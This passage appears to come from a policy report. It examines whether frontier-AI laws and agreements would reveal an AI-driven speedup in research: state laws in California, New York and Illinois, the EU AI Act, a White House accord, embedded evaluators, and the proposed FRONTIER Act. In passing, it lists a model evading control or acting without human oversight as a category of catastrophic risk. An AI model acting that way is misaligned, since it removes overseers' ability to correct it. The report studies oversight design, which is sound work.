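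A summary of this kind might be the first official document to mention a software-led acceleration, but the laws wouldn't require it to. California and New York define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Faster AI research isn't on this list. A company might leave it out, or discuss it as something that makes loss of control more likely, as Anthropic did with automated research in its August risk report.

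The three states also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. Those reports cover harm and deception, so they would reveal little about the causes of progress.

#### New York's disclosure statement

New York also has a power that could matter more. Its law bars large developers from developing or operating frontier models in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The law itself lists only basic facts, such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

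The office might be able to add training compute, or even R&D compute, to that list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. A company could object that the statement exists to identify developers, not to collect research data, and a court might agree. Companies must renew the statement every two years, which is far too infrequent to detect a speedup, but also after any material change in the information. If the statement included compute, a fast-growing company might have to renew it several times a year.

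#### Audits in Illinois

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on companies' own accounts of their compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

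The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor does not have to measure efficiency or count compute, but could get such data indirectly if the framework a company publishes under the law included a threshold like Anthropic's for AI-driven acceleration. The auditor could hardly judge compliance then without seeing how the company had estimated the acceleration and its causes.

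### Efficient models below the threshold

According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, those models are not legally frontier models in any of the three states. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but another company with equally efficient methods might not.

A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, so it can't escape the law by making its later models more efficient. But the law doesn't cover a company that never crosses the threshold, and better algorithms make it easier to build capable models while staying below it. A software-led acceleration would widen this gap faster. The EU's lower threshold postpones the problem by about two years, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold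 each year.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Training compute is hard for them to verify, since outside estimates for closed models can be several times too high or too low. Spending or public benchmark scores would be easier to check, though each would also cover some companies or models that pose little risk.

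### The laws side by side

| | US order and proposed rule (lapsed) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice of runs above 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total R&D compute | No, but size of large clusters | No | No | No | No |
| Division of R&D compute by use | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | No | No |
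| Efficiency test at fixed compute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Share of research done by AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who receives the data | Commerce Department | European Commission; national authorities on request | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; Department of Financial Services | Public; state emergency agency |
| How often | Quarterly | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵; otherwise on request | At each release; quarterly for internal use | At each release; quarterly for internal use; disclosure statement every two years | At each release; regularly for internal use; yearly audit from 2028 |
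| Models used only internally | Yes | Disputed | Risk summaries only | Risk summaries only | Risk summaries only |

A company could hand much of its research to AI agents, double its pace of progress without buying more chips, and keep its strongest model for internal use. State officials would receive a risk summary that might not mention the change. Once the company released a model, the European Commission could ask for its training compute and compare that with its test scores. Nobody would receive the figures that show the speedup most directly, such as efficiency gains at fixed compute.

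### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting.

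The government issued an executive order on the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

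Audits under the accord would be more useful for attribution if auditors could inspect compute records and report on them to the government. An audit of internal controls normally checks only whether a company follows its own procedures. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Regulation could require specific measurements, but a detailed reporting duty seems unlikely because the administration dislikes regulation.

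### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now have better access to some companies than any government has by law. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

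OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Continuing access lets evaluators see how a company's figures change from month to month, including those for unreleased models. METR is also present at both companies, so it could apply one definition of experiment compute or AI-led research to each. Even if confidentiality kept it from publishing a comparison, it could use the same standard to report whether each company's pace had changed.

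The agreements are still a weak substitute for a legal duty. The evaluators depend on the companies' continued cooperation, and the companies help decide what the evaluators examine and publish, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Publication delays also matter, because if an evaluator could detect a speedup after five months, a three-month delay would make the public wait eight months to learn of it.

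### Proposals for new duties

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, describes three levels of duty:

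| Level | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, registration and an annual audit |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

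The essay estimates that about five companies would be in the top group. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, to a federal under secretary. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

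Applying the new spending thresholds requires adding up what each company spends on AI development, which is closer to total R&D compute than anything in the state laws. The total would be a poor measure of compute on its own if it combined chips with salaries, and higher chip prices would look like more research. But a regulator that already required the total could ask for a breakdown with little extra work.

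The licensed verifiers might eventually see more than METR does now, since the bill gives them access to unredacted material. They would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would have a reason to examine the pace of progress only if they thought it affected that judgment.

Companies and researchers, rather than legislators, have proposed the more specific measurements. These include Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss, Anthropic's figures for AI's share of research, Davidson's efficiency gains at fixed compute, and Dean and Larsen's compute accounts. Developers could publish such figures without a new law, and California encourages them to disclose more than the law requires. But a company could stop whenever the figures became embarrassing, unless its framework committed it to continue.

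### Public or confidential reporting

Competitors would find much of the missing data useful. If a rival knew a model's exact training compute, it could compare that with the model's test scores to estimate how efficient the company's methods were. The Commerce Department described the information it planned to collect in 2024 as "extremely sensitive". It relied on the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

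The states make only some of the material public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's approach, in which companies disclose to regulators. But California and New York keep the summaries about internal use confidential and exempt them from public records requests. Companies can also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the original text for five years.

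Confidential reports can contain more detail, but they are useful only if they reach officials who understand them. New York's law explicitly lets its office share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law has an equivalent provision for incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries. In California, a warning about a software-led acceleration could therefore stay in a state emergency office whose staff have little experience with scaling laws, and never reach federal officials.

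Publishing only industry-wide averages partly protects companies' individual figures. If five companies report efficiency gains and the government publishes the average, each company can use its own figure to calculate the average of the other four. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure.

#### The case for verification

Publication lets independent researchers check a company's reported compute against its spending, electricity use and chip purchases, and notice when two companies have counted the same thing differently. Several such disagreements, including the one over R&D compute at Anthropic, persist because only a few people have seen the numbers.

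Published figures can also be too vague to help. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, did not show how close the company was to its threshold.

An independent audit can partly replace publication. An auditor could examine the raw records, confirm that the company had used the required definitions, and publish a statement that the figures were correct without disclosing them. This would protect trade secrets and still make false reporting risky. But it would not let outside researchers dispute the definitions or find an explanation the auditor had missed, so an audit works better for a number such as training compute than for a judgment such as METR's 80%.

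#### The case against burden

Reporting takes staff time, and vague rules make it take more. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

The Commerce Department estimated that complying with its 2024 rule would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work. If only five reported, each would spend 1,000 hours, which is still trivial for a business that spends billions of dollars on compute. The estimate may not include time spent settling hard classification questions, however.

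Most of the missing figures should already exist. A company can't plan chip purchases without knowing how it uses its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had pretraining loss ready to publish. The objection that reporting is too burdensome is stronger for reference training runs, which take chips away from other work, and for estimates of AI's share of research, which required Anthropic to classify thousands of tasks. It is also stronger for small developers, who should be exempt from reporting either one.

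Data on recent efficiency gains are best reported in confidence to the government, which needs them quickly and in detail, because they are also what competitors would most like to see. Training compute and broad shares of R&D compute could become public after about a year. By then they would give competitors little help with current methods, but researchers could still use them to check earlier claims about the causes of progress.
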